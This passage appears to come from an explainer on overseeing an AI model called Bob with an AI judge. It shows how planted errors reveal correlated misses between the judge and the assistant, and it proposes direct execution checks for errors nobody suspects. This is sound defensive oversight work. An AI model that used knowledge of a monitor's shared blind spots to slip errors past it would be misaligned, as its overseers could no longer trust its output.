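Developers who plant errors to compare Bob's skill with the judge's can use the same test to look for shared mistakes. Suppose the judge and the assistant separately examine 200 flawed analyses and each misses the flaw in 40. If their misses were independent, both would miss the flaw in about 8 of the analyses. If the misses had a correlation of 0.4, that number would be about 21. Developers should compare Bob's misses with the judge's in the same way.

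This test covers only errors that somebody knows how to plant. If everyone at the company wrongly believes that the averaging function skips blank entries, nobody will plant that mistake. But anyone can run the function on a list containing 10, a blank and 20. It will return 15 if it skips the blank and 10 if it counts the blank as zero, whatever the judge, the assistant and the debaters believe. Developers could run a check like this on every function an analysis uses, so that finding a mistake does not depend on someone suspecting it first.
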